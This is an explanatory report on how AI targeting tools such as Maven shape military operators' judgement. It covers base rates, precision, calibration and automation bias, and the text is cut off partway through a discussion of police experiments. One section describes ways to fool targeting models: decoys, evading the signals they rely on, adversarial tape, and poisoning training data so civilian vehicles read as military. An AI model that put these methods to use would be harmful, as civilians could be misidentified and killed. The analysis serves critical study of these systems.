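# Human and machine prediction in combat: how AI outputs change operators' judgement

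## What do people and machines predict when choosing targets?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what or whom to attack, and with which weapon. It relies on predictions, which are estimates of something not yet known. The unknown may be in the present, such as whether a radar track is a hostile aircraft, or in the future, such as whether that aircraft will attack. Commanders and their staffs have always made such estimates, sometimes badly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

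Computers have helped with this work for decades. Older software follows fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*), and always gives the same output for the same input. Newer software learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data and applies them to new cases, and people often find it hard to follow how it got from input to output. The operator is the person who receives a machine's prediction and acts on it, and may be anyone from a radar crew member to a commander approving a strike.

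### From a satellite picture to a strike

In an invented case, a corps is fighting along a river. At 6:10 one morning, a satellite photographs a long truck under a tarpaulin beside a grain store in a village on the far bank. The truck might be carrying rockets or grain.

The first prediction is about what an object is, such as whether a truck is military. In the American army, a computer-vision model may well make this prediction first, through Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme for targeting. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer, described the process in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The models search hundreds of kilometres of satellite imagery at once for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. They flag each detection as a likely target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the flag.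 The analyst therefore makes a second prediction with the model's answer already on the screen.

People are harder to identify than trucks, since a fighter and a farmer can look the same from above. Software therefore relies on indirect signs. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, describes a fictional attack based on technology already in use. In it, an army's software uses call records, social media contacts and facial recognition cameras to score every resident of a town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force. An analyst then has to confirm or reject the score.

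Identifying a target can also involve several predictions made by different parties. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the account of a survivor, Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. On this account, Maven found the vehicle, but the commander seems to have made the further prediction that the men inside were a threat.

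Next, people predict intent, such as whether the truck's crew will fire soon. If the truck is an enemy launcher, the answer mostly determines how urgent the attack is. With an unidentified aircraft, or a man on a phone, it may determine whether there is a target at all. People still make most of these predictions, but software now informs them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models help analysts interpret what an adversary means to do, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The help can be as simple as translation. In the story from Airwars, a machine translates a text message from a regional dialect, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The duty translator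 is away, and the analyst doesn't speak the dialect.

The next thing to predict is whether the truck is still where it was photographed at ten past six, since a truck can leave in a minute. How much this matters depends on how soon the strike follows. Chabrier-Montijo wrote that the new tools had cut the time between identifying and attacking a target from days to minutes. Planned air strikes are slower. The American cycle for them runs to 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike, even when all goes well. Somebody has to check on a truck again, usually by watching a drone's video feed in which software picks out vehicles. A building doesn't move, but its use can change. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American intelligence maps had failed to show that the school in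 Minab, Iran, had been converted to civilian use.

The last prediction is how many civilians the strike will harm. Staff officers match a weapon to the target and to the amount of destruction they want, and software can calculate the weapon's likely effects. It is harder to find out who is there, and the calculation doesn't show whether, for example, a family is sheltering in a grain store. For that, officers need other evidence, such as footage of people coming and going, and they have to predict that what the footage showed an hour ago is still true.

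Choosing a target involves several predictions, and an error in any of them can make the strike fail. Suppose a truck is 90 per cent likely to be a launcher and 90 per cent likely to be at the location shown in an image. If these probabilities are independent, the chance of hitting a launcher is 81 per cent, assuming the weapon works.

### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define AI decision-support systems by six functions. These systems take in all kinds of data, generate information suited to each user's role, and let users build their own displays. They also automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision, share their information with other authorised users, and exchange data directly with other military systems.

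The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the most prominent example. It takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, electronic communications and the positions of friendly units. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The system produces a shared map and draws yellow boxes around objects that computer-vision models have detected. Once a user picks a target, the system ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. When a person approves, the software sends the target and the fire order to the artillery's own command system. The user can then watch the effects through the same interface.

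Maven differs from an autonomous weapon because a person intervenes after the system flags a target and before a weapon is fired. Nadibaidze and colleagues, following the International Committee of the Red Cross, define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Some air defences have had such a mode since the 1980s. The American Patriot and Aegis systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators activate it.

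The operator's part in targeting can vary a great deal. In May 2026, Palantir representatives gave the defence publisher Janes the example of the company's software sending a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, also quotes the company's UK defence lead as saying that the software adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Officials and experts don't agree on how to classify these systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that "autonomous weapons" has no shared meaning. Emelia Probasco, who once held authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, thinks Maven is itself a weapons system and that soldiers should train on it as one,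 according to the news site Hvylya, which cites Manson's book on Maven.

The argument has become more pressing as the software has spread. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official there credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, about 340 a day. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

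### Prediction and judgement

The most influential account of what is left for people when machines do the predicting comes from *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), which splits a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information. Judgement specifies payoffs, which means settling what matters, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and what to do given a prediction. Two commanders can therefore share a prediction but differ in judgement. Both may accept that a truck is 70 per cent likely to be a launcher, but one fires because rockets are falling on a town behind the lines, while the other waits because refugees slept in the village last night.

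They then apply an idea from economics. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, but somebody must still decide what the possible outcomes are worth, so human judgement should become more valuable.

They allow an exception. Where people can state their judgement precisely in advance, a machine can apply it to any number of cases, and decisions drift towards the top of the organisation: the commander commands and the machines execute. In medicine some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment. Others, such as diabetes or depression, depend on the patient, and there it is better to show the doctor the prediction and let the doctor decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war mostly resembles diabetes. Its data are unreliable and its aims disputed, so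 judgement will spread down the ranks, to junior soldiers who must weigh local politics along with the output on the screen. They sort military tasks like this:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

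The top right-hand cell combines a clear order with poor pictures. A machine told to destroy launchers will then apply the order just as readily to grain trucks that it mistakes for launchers.

Others have adopted the distinction between prediction and judgement. *Prediction Machines*, a US Air Force Academy course text, teaches cadets that AI supplies only one component of intelligence, prediction. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) likewise holds that AI will improve planning and short-term forecasting but that nobody can rely on it for judgement.

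### Judgement inside the prediction

The scheme puts prediction first and judgement second. A serious objection is that much of the judging has already happened by the time the operator receives the machine's estimate, so the estimate isn't neutral.

The software flags anyone whose score reaches a set threshold. In the Airwars story, the threshold for being classed as a member of the enemy army is seven, and the suspect, Christo, scores seven. With a threshold of eight, he would not be flagged on the same evidence. A lower threshold misses fewer fighters but flags more civilians, so choosing one means deciding how many wrongly flagged civilians are acceptable to avoid missing one fighter. This is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement. Somebody made that choice before the analyst's shift began, and the analyst is given the classification and three minutes to review it.

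The training data can reflect an even earlier choice about who counts as a fighter. Before a model can learn to recognise "fighters" from labelled examples, someone has to decide whether the label covers an army cook, a policeman who works for the enemy's government, or a man who once hid rifles in his barn. The model will reproduce whatever the labellers decided. Testing may not expose a bad decision, because the usual test compares the model's output with labels of the same kind. If the labellers counted policemen as fighters, a model that flags policemen will look accurate.

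Some of the judgement made in advance is visible to staff. In the procedure Chabrier-Montijo described, they vet each detection against a list of high-value targets, a set of selection standards and a table of attack guidance, all of which the commander approved before the machine flagged anything. Staff can read these judgements and know whose they are. If a contractor's engineer picked a threshold, they may not know who chose it or what it is. Analysts also feed their own judgement back into the model, perhaps unintentionally, because their decisions to accept or reject detections are used to refine it.

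The newest software blurs the division further. Klare reports that after Palantir added a language model to Maven in late 2024, commanders could use it to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. Such a ranking depends on somebody's view of what is important, so even a poor ranking, or one that a commander overrules, is hard to describe as merely filling in missing information.

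Goldfarb and Lindsay have a fair reply to this objection. They count choosing which data to collect and which predictions to make as human work, and they say the open question is "who makes the motivating judgments and when." An engineer who sets a threshold is exercising the same judgement that easier prediction has made more valuable. The distinction between prediction and judgement therefore still describes what goes into a decision, but it works much less well as a way to divide the work between machines and the operator.

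An army will not necessarily supply more judgement when judgement becomes more valuable. Using Maven, the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) adds that army leaders hoped to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) had warned that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war, or present to a lesser degree than in business.

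### Trusting the machine too much or too little

With so little time, the operator's decision depends heavily on how far they trust the flag, and people sometimes trust it too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. The analyst in the Airwars story makes the first error when, short of time, he looks at only some of the evidence against Christo and confirms the score.

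Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, a radar operator who once saw the software mistake a flock of geese for a drone might ignore its drone warnings from then on and trust her own reading of the screen, even though she is wrong more often than the software.

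## How likely is a flagged target to be a real one?

How far an operator should trust a flag depends on how often flags are right. That depends on both the system's accuracy and how rare real targets are among the people or objects it examines, so an operator can't work it out from the advertised accuracy alone.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an army tracks 100,000 people in a province, and 2,000 of them are fighters. The base rate, or share of real targets, is 2 per cent. The army's software flags 95 per cent of the fighters (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). The seller could truthfully call this software 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 95 of every 100 people correctly.

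The operator sees only the flags and needs to know their precision, meaning the share that are correct. The software flags 1,900 of the 2,000 fighters. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000 people, which comes to 4,900. Only 1,900 of the 6,800 flags, or 28 per cent, are therefore correct. Overall accuracy can hide this. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate, because 98,000 of the 100,000 people are not fighters.

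The general calculation is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. If the army picks one person at random, the chance that this is a fighter whom the software flags is b × d. The chance that it is a non-fighter whom the software flags is (1 − b) × f. Every flag falls on one or the other, so the chance that a flag is right is:

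precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With the numbers above, that is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28 per cent.

Writing the same rule with odds shows how strong the evidence from a flag is. Before the flag, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 49. The software is 19 times as likely to flag a fighter as a non-fighter (95 per cent against 5), so a flag multiplies the odds by 19, to 19 to 49. The flag is strong evidence, but fighters are so rare that a flagged person is still probably not one. The operator can be more confident about people the software didn't flag, since only 100 of those 93,200 people are fighters, about one in 930.

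Finding those last 100 fighters would raise the precision only from 28 to 29 per cent. Cutting the false alarms raises it far more. If engineers reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, the software wrongly flags 196 people instead of 4,900, and about 91 per cent of its flags are right. But if the army then uses the improved software in a province where only 0.5 per cent of people are fighters, the precision drops to about 70 per cent.

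| | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 2% | 5% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| Improved software | 2% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 196 | 91% |
| Improved software, quieter province | 0.5% | 0.2% | 475 | 199 | 70% |

The software is identical in the last two rows. An operator who moved from one province to the other would see the same kind of flag but be wrong roughly three times as often. In a real war nobody has a reliable count of the fighters in a province, so the operator may not know which row applies.

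American planners have used the base rate to argue for automation at sea. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes their reasoning. Once a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, almost anything still there is hostile, so an algorithm may be good enough even if it can't tell which ship it has found. If 60 per cent of the contacts in the zone are enemy vessels, then even with the original software's 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 97 per cent of the contacts it flagged would be enemy vessels. This depends on civilians having left, and a fishing crew with a broken radio may not know that there is a zone.

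Searching a wide area has the opposite effect, because most of what the software examines is then harmless. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that the software still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 500 square kilometres would yield 5,000 false detections. Even if the area held 500 real military vehicles and the software found them all, only one detection in eleven would be correct.

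### How sure is sure enough?

A probability doesn't tell a commander whether to attack. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the target is real, W the harm of attacking wrongly, and M the harm of wrongly holding back. An attack goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × W. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected harm is p × M. Attacking is the less harmful choice only if

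(1 − p) × W < p × M, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

The probability threshold for a strike is 50 per cent if killing the wrong person is as bad as letting a fighter go, and 95 per cent if it is 19 times as bad.

The formula can also be used to work out what values would justify a person's decision. The original software's flags are right 28 per cent of the time, so an officer who attacks on a flag alone is acting as if missing a fighter were more than two and a half times as bad as killing someone who isn't one, though few officers would say they believe this.

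A high threshold of certainty still permits many errors when there are many attacks. At the American pace of about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, an army that was exactly 95 per cent sure each time would expect to hit about 17 wrong targets a day.

The threshold for flagging a target should depend on the action the flag will be used to justify. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes software that the American-led headquarters in Afghanistan used from 2020 to warn of insurgent attacks on government centres. Its operators tuned it like a cancer screening test, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. This was sensible because a false alarm took up some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack could kill dozens of people. The analysts treated each warning as raw reporting and compared it with other intelligence. The same flags would have been a poor basis for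 an air strike. A flag may justify sending a drone to look without justifying a missile, so the person who receives it needs to know which use its threshold was set for.

How far an operator relies on a flag should also depend on the location. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recounts officials telling her that an algorithm's miss at sea hits water, while a miss in a city hits civilians. The machine is better suited to the emptied sea zone, where most contacts are hostile and most mistakes do little harm. In a city, most people are civilians and a mistake may kill a family, so a flag is less likely to be right and the operator needs to be more certain before acting on it.

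### Waiting, and limits that are not costs

The formula covers only two choices, attacking now or never attacking. Usually the commander can also wait and look again, which can be the best choice even when the probability is above the threshold.

If a commander is 96 per cent sure that the truck by the grain store is a rocket launcher, an attack has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. With the harm of missing a launcher set at 1 and the harm of a wrong attack at 19, attacking has an expected harm of 0.04 × 19, or 0.76. Giving up has an expected harm of 0.96, so attacking is the better choice under the formula. But if ten more minutes of drone footage would show for certain what the truck is, with a 10 per cent chance that a real launcher would get away first, waiting has an expected harm of only 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Waiting remains better than attacking until the chance of losing a launcher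 reaches about 79 per cent, as it might if the crew were already raising the rockets.

Soldiers call this "tactical patience". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, cites American army guidance on it as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Software can make patience easier by detecting people faster. In one case from Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike, and an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same footage, it detected him in less than a second. Armies can use the time saved to look again or to attack sooner.

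The formula also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any harm. If missing a fighter were 99 times as bad as killing a bystander, perhaps because the fighter was about to blow up a crowded station, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. An army could then attack 100 people, one by one, expecting to kill one fighter. Many people would say that this is wrong whatever the benefit, because each of the other 99 has a right not to be killed on such a small chance of being a fighter. Making W larger doesn't capture this objection. If W were infinite, the threshold would be 100 per cent and nobody could ever attack anything. A moral limit has to be set separately from the formula, for instance as a minimum probability that applies however much is at stake. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets its own standards of certainty.

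It also matters who sets W and M. The harm of a wrong attack falls mostly on people in the village and the harm of holding back mostly on the attacker's own soldiers, so a commander who sets these values is weighing strangers' lives against those of people he knows.

### When the number on the screen isn't a probability

A commander needs a probability to apply any threshold, but many systems supply only a score that looks like one. Christo's score of seven out of ten in the Airwars story, for instance, doesn't mean there is a 70 per cent chance that he belongs to the enemy force; the chance might be 90 per cent or 5 per cent. To find out, somebody would have to take a large number of people who scored seven, establish by other means who they were, and calculate what share were fighters.

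Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 predictions it marks as 85 per cent certain turn out to be true. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If 2 per cent of the 100,000 people in the province were fighters, a program that gave every person a 2 per cent chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator couldn't use it to work out who the fighters were.

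A probability that was accurate when engineers tested it can become wrong when the base rate changes. If the improved software displayed "91 per cent" beside every flag, that figure would be right on average in the first province but too high in the quieter one, where 70 per cent of flagged targets are real.

It may also be unclear which prediction the number refers to. The ICRC gives an example of what a system might display: with 85 per cent confidence, a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and the best response is to hit it with long-range artillery. This contains at least three predictions: that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy and that it is a threat. If the 85 per cent comes from an image model, it probably covers only the first. If each prediction were independently 85 per cent likely, all three would be true only 61 per cent of the time.

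Language models make the problem worse, because their output may contain no number, or one that wasn't calculated as the probability that the target is real. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so the probabilities it calculates are probabilities of words. It produces "very likely" or "85 per cent" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The number might still match the facts reasonably well, but an army could only know this by comparing many such statements with known answers from the same kind of war. No such comparison seems to be public for the models that armies use in targeting.

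Shoker and Dorsey (2026) warn in *Testing the Limits* that language models can produce confident but incorrect outputs. They say companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, which reveals little about how the models behave in a hurried military headquarters. They also say that models optimised for engagement can encourage users to defer to them.

Operators lose the most information when a model summarises other models' guesses. CSIS reports that a former Maven official told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns across time. If a model read 40 detections along a road and wrote that an artillery unit was moving up to the river, the sentence would read the same whether 12 or 38 of the detections were correct. An officer who saw the detections as 40 yellow boxes could at least click on a few to check them.

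Raven Sentry's forecasts were easier to check. A typical forecast might predict 41 deaths in an attack, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 55. If the system was well calibrated, the real number would fall inside the stated range about 95 times in 100. But Raven Sentry ran full-time for only ten months before the war ended, which left little time to check its calibration.

### Why a tested accuracy may not last

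Engineers measure detection and false-alarm rates on a particular set of examples, so the rates apply to a war only to the extent that the war resembles those examples.

Flagged targets are often not real ones. According to *Point, click, destroy*, some Maven models had success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. At sea, spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose the ship it was tracking. A human observer would notice the snow or spray and become more careful. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that a targeting model in an unfamiliar place may keep giving confident but wrong answers, with no sign that anything has changed.

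Engineers can repair this kind of failure. Manson told Bateman that in the first months of the Ukraine war, the American team gathered new satellite images and got companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. But a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Spahr's main technical lesson from Afghanistan was that a model needs constant upkeep by people who notice when its sources or surroundings have changed.

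More images don't help AI identify a target if nothing in them distinguishes it from a non-target. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian developer whose remotely controlled machine guns detect and track people automatically says AI might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may be wearing the same uniform. His company therefore left out an automatic firing option.

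A prediction can also fail because the records behind it are old, like the intelligence maps that did not show the school in Minab as civilian. On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the school and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite imagery, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that the building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound and that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

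Better image recognition wouldn't necessarily catch such an error. A model would correctly detect that the building is still standing at the listed coordinates, but the database entry for the building's use would still be wrong. Many such entries gradually become outdated. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year and nobody updates the list, nearly 10 per cent of its entries will be wrong after a decade.

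### An enemy who wants the machine to be wrong

An enemy will deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. The ICRC points out that people must always expect deception in war, and that an adversary who behaves unpredictably on purpose can quickly make training data obsolete. Decoys are the simplest case. If an army puts out ten convincing dummies for every real launcher, and the software is as likely to flag a dummy as a launcher, then at most one flag in eleven will be a real launcher, however well the software scored in testing.

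Fighters can also avoid the signs that the software relies on. Suppose the software in the province of 100,000 people depends heavily on phone records, and the fighters find out. Many leave their phones at home, and the detection rate falls from 95 to 50 per cent. Farmers have no reason to do the same, so the original software still flags 4,900 people by mistake, and those who know least about the system are the most likely to be among them. The software's precision drops from 28 to 17 per cent.

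Some attacks aim at the model itself. ARI describes experiments in which strips of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system confidently read it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy might also slip false examples into the training data, so that the model learns to mistake a certain kind of civilian vehicle for a military one. If the test data contained the same false examples, neither the operator nor an ordinary test would detect the error.

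Experts disagree about how well current systems withstand deception. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* argues that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, although it needs continuous new data from the front to stay accurate. Simulation results are less encouraging. For *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its own and other models write software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. The best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47 per cent. It hit a drab vehicle that blended into its surroundings on only 8 per cent, and no model's software worked consistently against camouflage, decoys or a driver who tried to escape.

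These results aren't directly comparable, because the models in the simulation had only a dozen test flights to develop their code, whereas Ukraine's engineers have had years of combat footage. But the simulation does show how steeply performance can fall when a target is harder to see, and few vehicles in a war zone are as conspicuous as the simulation's red and white targets.

### Errors that enter the data as successes

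An army could correct many of these faults if it found out which predictions had been wrong, but often it doesn't. After a strike, the people who could identify the dead may also have been killed, or may be on the other side of the front.

Suppose the army attacks 100 people whom the original software has flagged. On average, 28 are fighters and 72 are not. If staff officers record every man killed as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, the log may show 100 correct predictions. If engineers then retrain the model on the log, it will learn to treat the habits of those 72 people as signs of a fighter and will flag more people like them. If they also test the new model against the log, it will seem to have improved.

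The same thing can happen without a strike. Maven's models learn from analysts' decisions, so when a hurried analyst accepts a wrong detection, it becomes a human-approved training example. Missed targets are even harder to find, because analysts rarely investigate the people and vehicles that the software passed over.

Automating the assessment of strikes may not help establish whether flagged targets were real. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists finding targets, hitting them and assessing a strike's effectiveness among the tasks that AI now performs. Software can compare images from before and after a strike and detect that a vehicle has burned, but this doesn't show that it was the right vehicle. A model that mistook a grain truck for a launcher before the strike may well make the same mistake afterwards.

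To measure the error rate reliably, investigators would have to take a random sample of flags, including some that nobody acted on, and establish whether each target was real without using the evidence that produced the flag. Journalists reported an error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. That figure is only as reliable as the method its checkers used to decide who was a militant.

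### What the published figures measure

Armies say more about the speed of their systems than about how often the flags are right. For example, the Pentagon has reported that new tools for mapping the civilian environment, including one built for Maven, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

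The older accuracy figures for Maven are out of date. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia in 2017 were wrong, which is one of the few public figures that amount to a measure of precision. The next year in Afghanistan, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS says that, by all accounts, the system has improved dramatically since then, but doesn't give a newer error rate.

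Spahr reports that Raven Sentry was about 70 per cent accurate in October 2020 but does not define accuracy. The figure could mean that attacks followed 70 per cent of the warnings, or that the system warned of 70 per cent of the attacks. A system could warn of every attack even if most of its warnings were false, for example by issuing a warning for every town every week.

More recent figures are available for general-purpose models, though not for the military's own. Innodata's *AI Aircraft Detection from Space* reports a test of nine such models, none specially trained for the task, on 300 satellite images. The best was nearly 88 per cent accurate at counting aircraft but only about 55 per cent accurate at sorting them into seven types. An airfield commander would want to know both how many aircraft there are and whether they are bombers. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger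 models have since replaced them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results on how well newer models classify people. It generated artificial social media posts for two fictional protest movements and had the models sort the users into people of interest, their close associates and bystanders. Its Mythos Preview model did best. An average case was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read, and the model finished in about 11 minutes. Anthropic regards the results as a comparison between models, not a measure of how they would perform on real people.

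Another reason not to carry such scores over to a war is that Anthropic used F1, which combines precision with the detection rate, and precision depends on the base rate. The improved software in the invented example has an F1 of 0.93 in the first province and 0.81 in the quieter one. Its score in a test would depend on how many fighters the testers included.

The evidence on target recognition aboard weapons is mixed. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she had investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has reported better results. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial in which drones from seven companies had to find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without a pilot's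 help. Six companies passed by succeeding in at least two of three attempts.

The pass mark was low, since a drone that hits its target half the time would pass half the time. More importantly, the trial measured whether a drone could hit its assigned vehicle. The ministry doesn't mention any buses or ambulances on the course, and without them a trial can't measure how often a drone would choose the wrong vehicle.

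False-alarm rates are even rarer. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, citing CSIS, gives a rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by their sound. If that means 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, an operator can trust nearly every alarm. If it means the system mistakes 1.6 per cent of other noises for drones, a station that picks up 1,000 tractors, motorbikes and generators in a night will raise about 16 false alarms. If a single drone also passes that night and the system detects it, about 16 of the 17 alarms will be false.

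## How do operators form expectations in combat?

An operator who hears an alarm at night may have a minute to act, and she already has some idea of what is out there. She doesn't stop to apply Bayes' rule, but her expectation works like a base rate in that the more she expects a drone, the less evidence she needs to believe there is one. This expectation comes from briefings, training and what happened last time rather than from a count of past cases. It can also change how she interprets the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule keeps the base rate and the evidence separate.

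### Recognising a situation

The best-known account of fast decisions under pressure comes from firefighting. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein began studying how fire commanders choose between options. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions". The chief said he just followed protocol, but then admitted that it was unwritten.

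In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) reports that his team went through more than 30 difficult fires with the fire commanders and examined 156 points at which a commander could reasonably have done something else. The commanders had made more than 80 per cent of their decisions in under a minute. Klein's team had expected them to compare a couple of options each time, but the commanders said they hadn't compared any.

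In what Klein called recognition-primed decision-making, an experienced person recognises a situation as one of a familiar kind. Recognition supplies the cues that matter, what to expect next, a sensible goal and a typical action (Klein, 2008). Suppose an artillery officer has already found a dozen rocket launchers under tarpaulins beside farm buildings. When she sees a truck by a grain store, she immediately looks at its length and tracks, expects a crew and a loading vehicle to appear, and thinks of firing.

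She then imagines carrying out the action to check whether the shells would arrive before the truck leaves and whether they would hit the house next door. If the action almost works, she adjusts it, and if it fails, she tries the next most typical one. She carries out the first action that seems good enough.

In targeting, imagining an attack tests the plan but not the prediction behind it, which is a serious gap. An officer who mistakes a grain truck for a launcher can imagine shells hitting it and conclude that the plan will work. In Klein's model, she should stop and reassess if events violate her expectations, for instance if children climb out of the cab. This checks the prediction, but only if she notices the children and doesn't explain them away.

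Klein cites a good deal of evidence for the model. Officers on American cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system compared options less than 5 per cent of the time in real incidents. In an experiment with chess players, the first moves that came to mind were much better than chance. But much of the evidence comes from interviews after the event, and people often can't say accurately why they made a decision. Klein also treats what experts do as the standard, on the grounds that many field decisions have no right answer. The question of whether a truck is a launcher does have a right answer, so it matters how often fast recognition is wrong.

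### What happens when the expectation is wrong

Police experiments have directly measured the effect of a false expectation. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator and randomly varied what a dispatcher told them beforehand. The officers then met a man who matched the description and quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. According to Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, 28 per cent of officers who heard only the original call shot him, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard an update that he appeared to be holding a gun and 6 per cent of those who heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

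One sentence from a dispatcher therefore made a tenfold difference to how often officers shot a man holding a phone. A report of a gun is still evidence of a gun, and an officer who ignores it may react too slowly to an armed man. These figures cover only encounters with a phone, so they don't show whether the officers gave the message too much weight.

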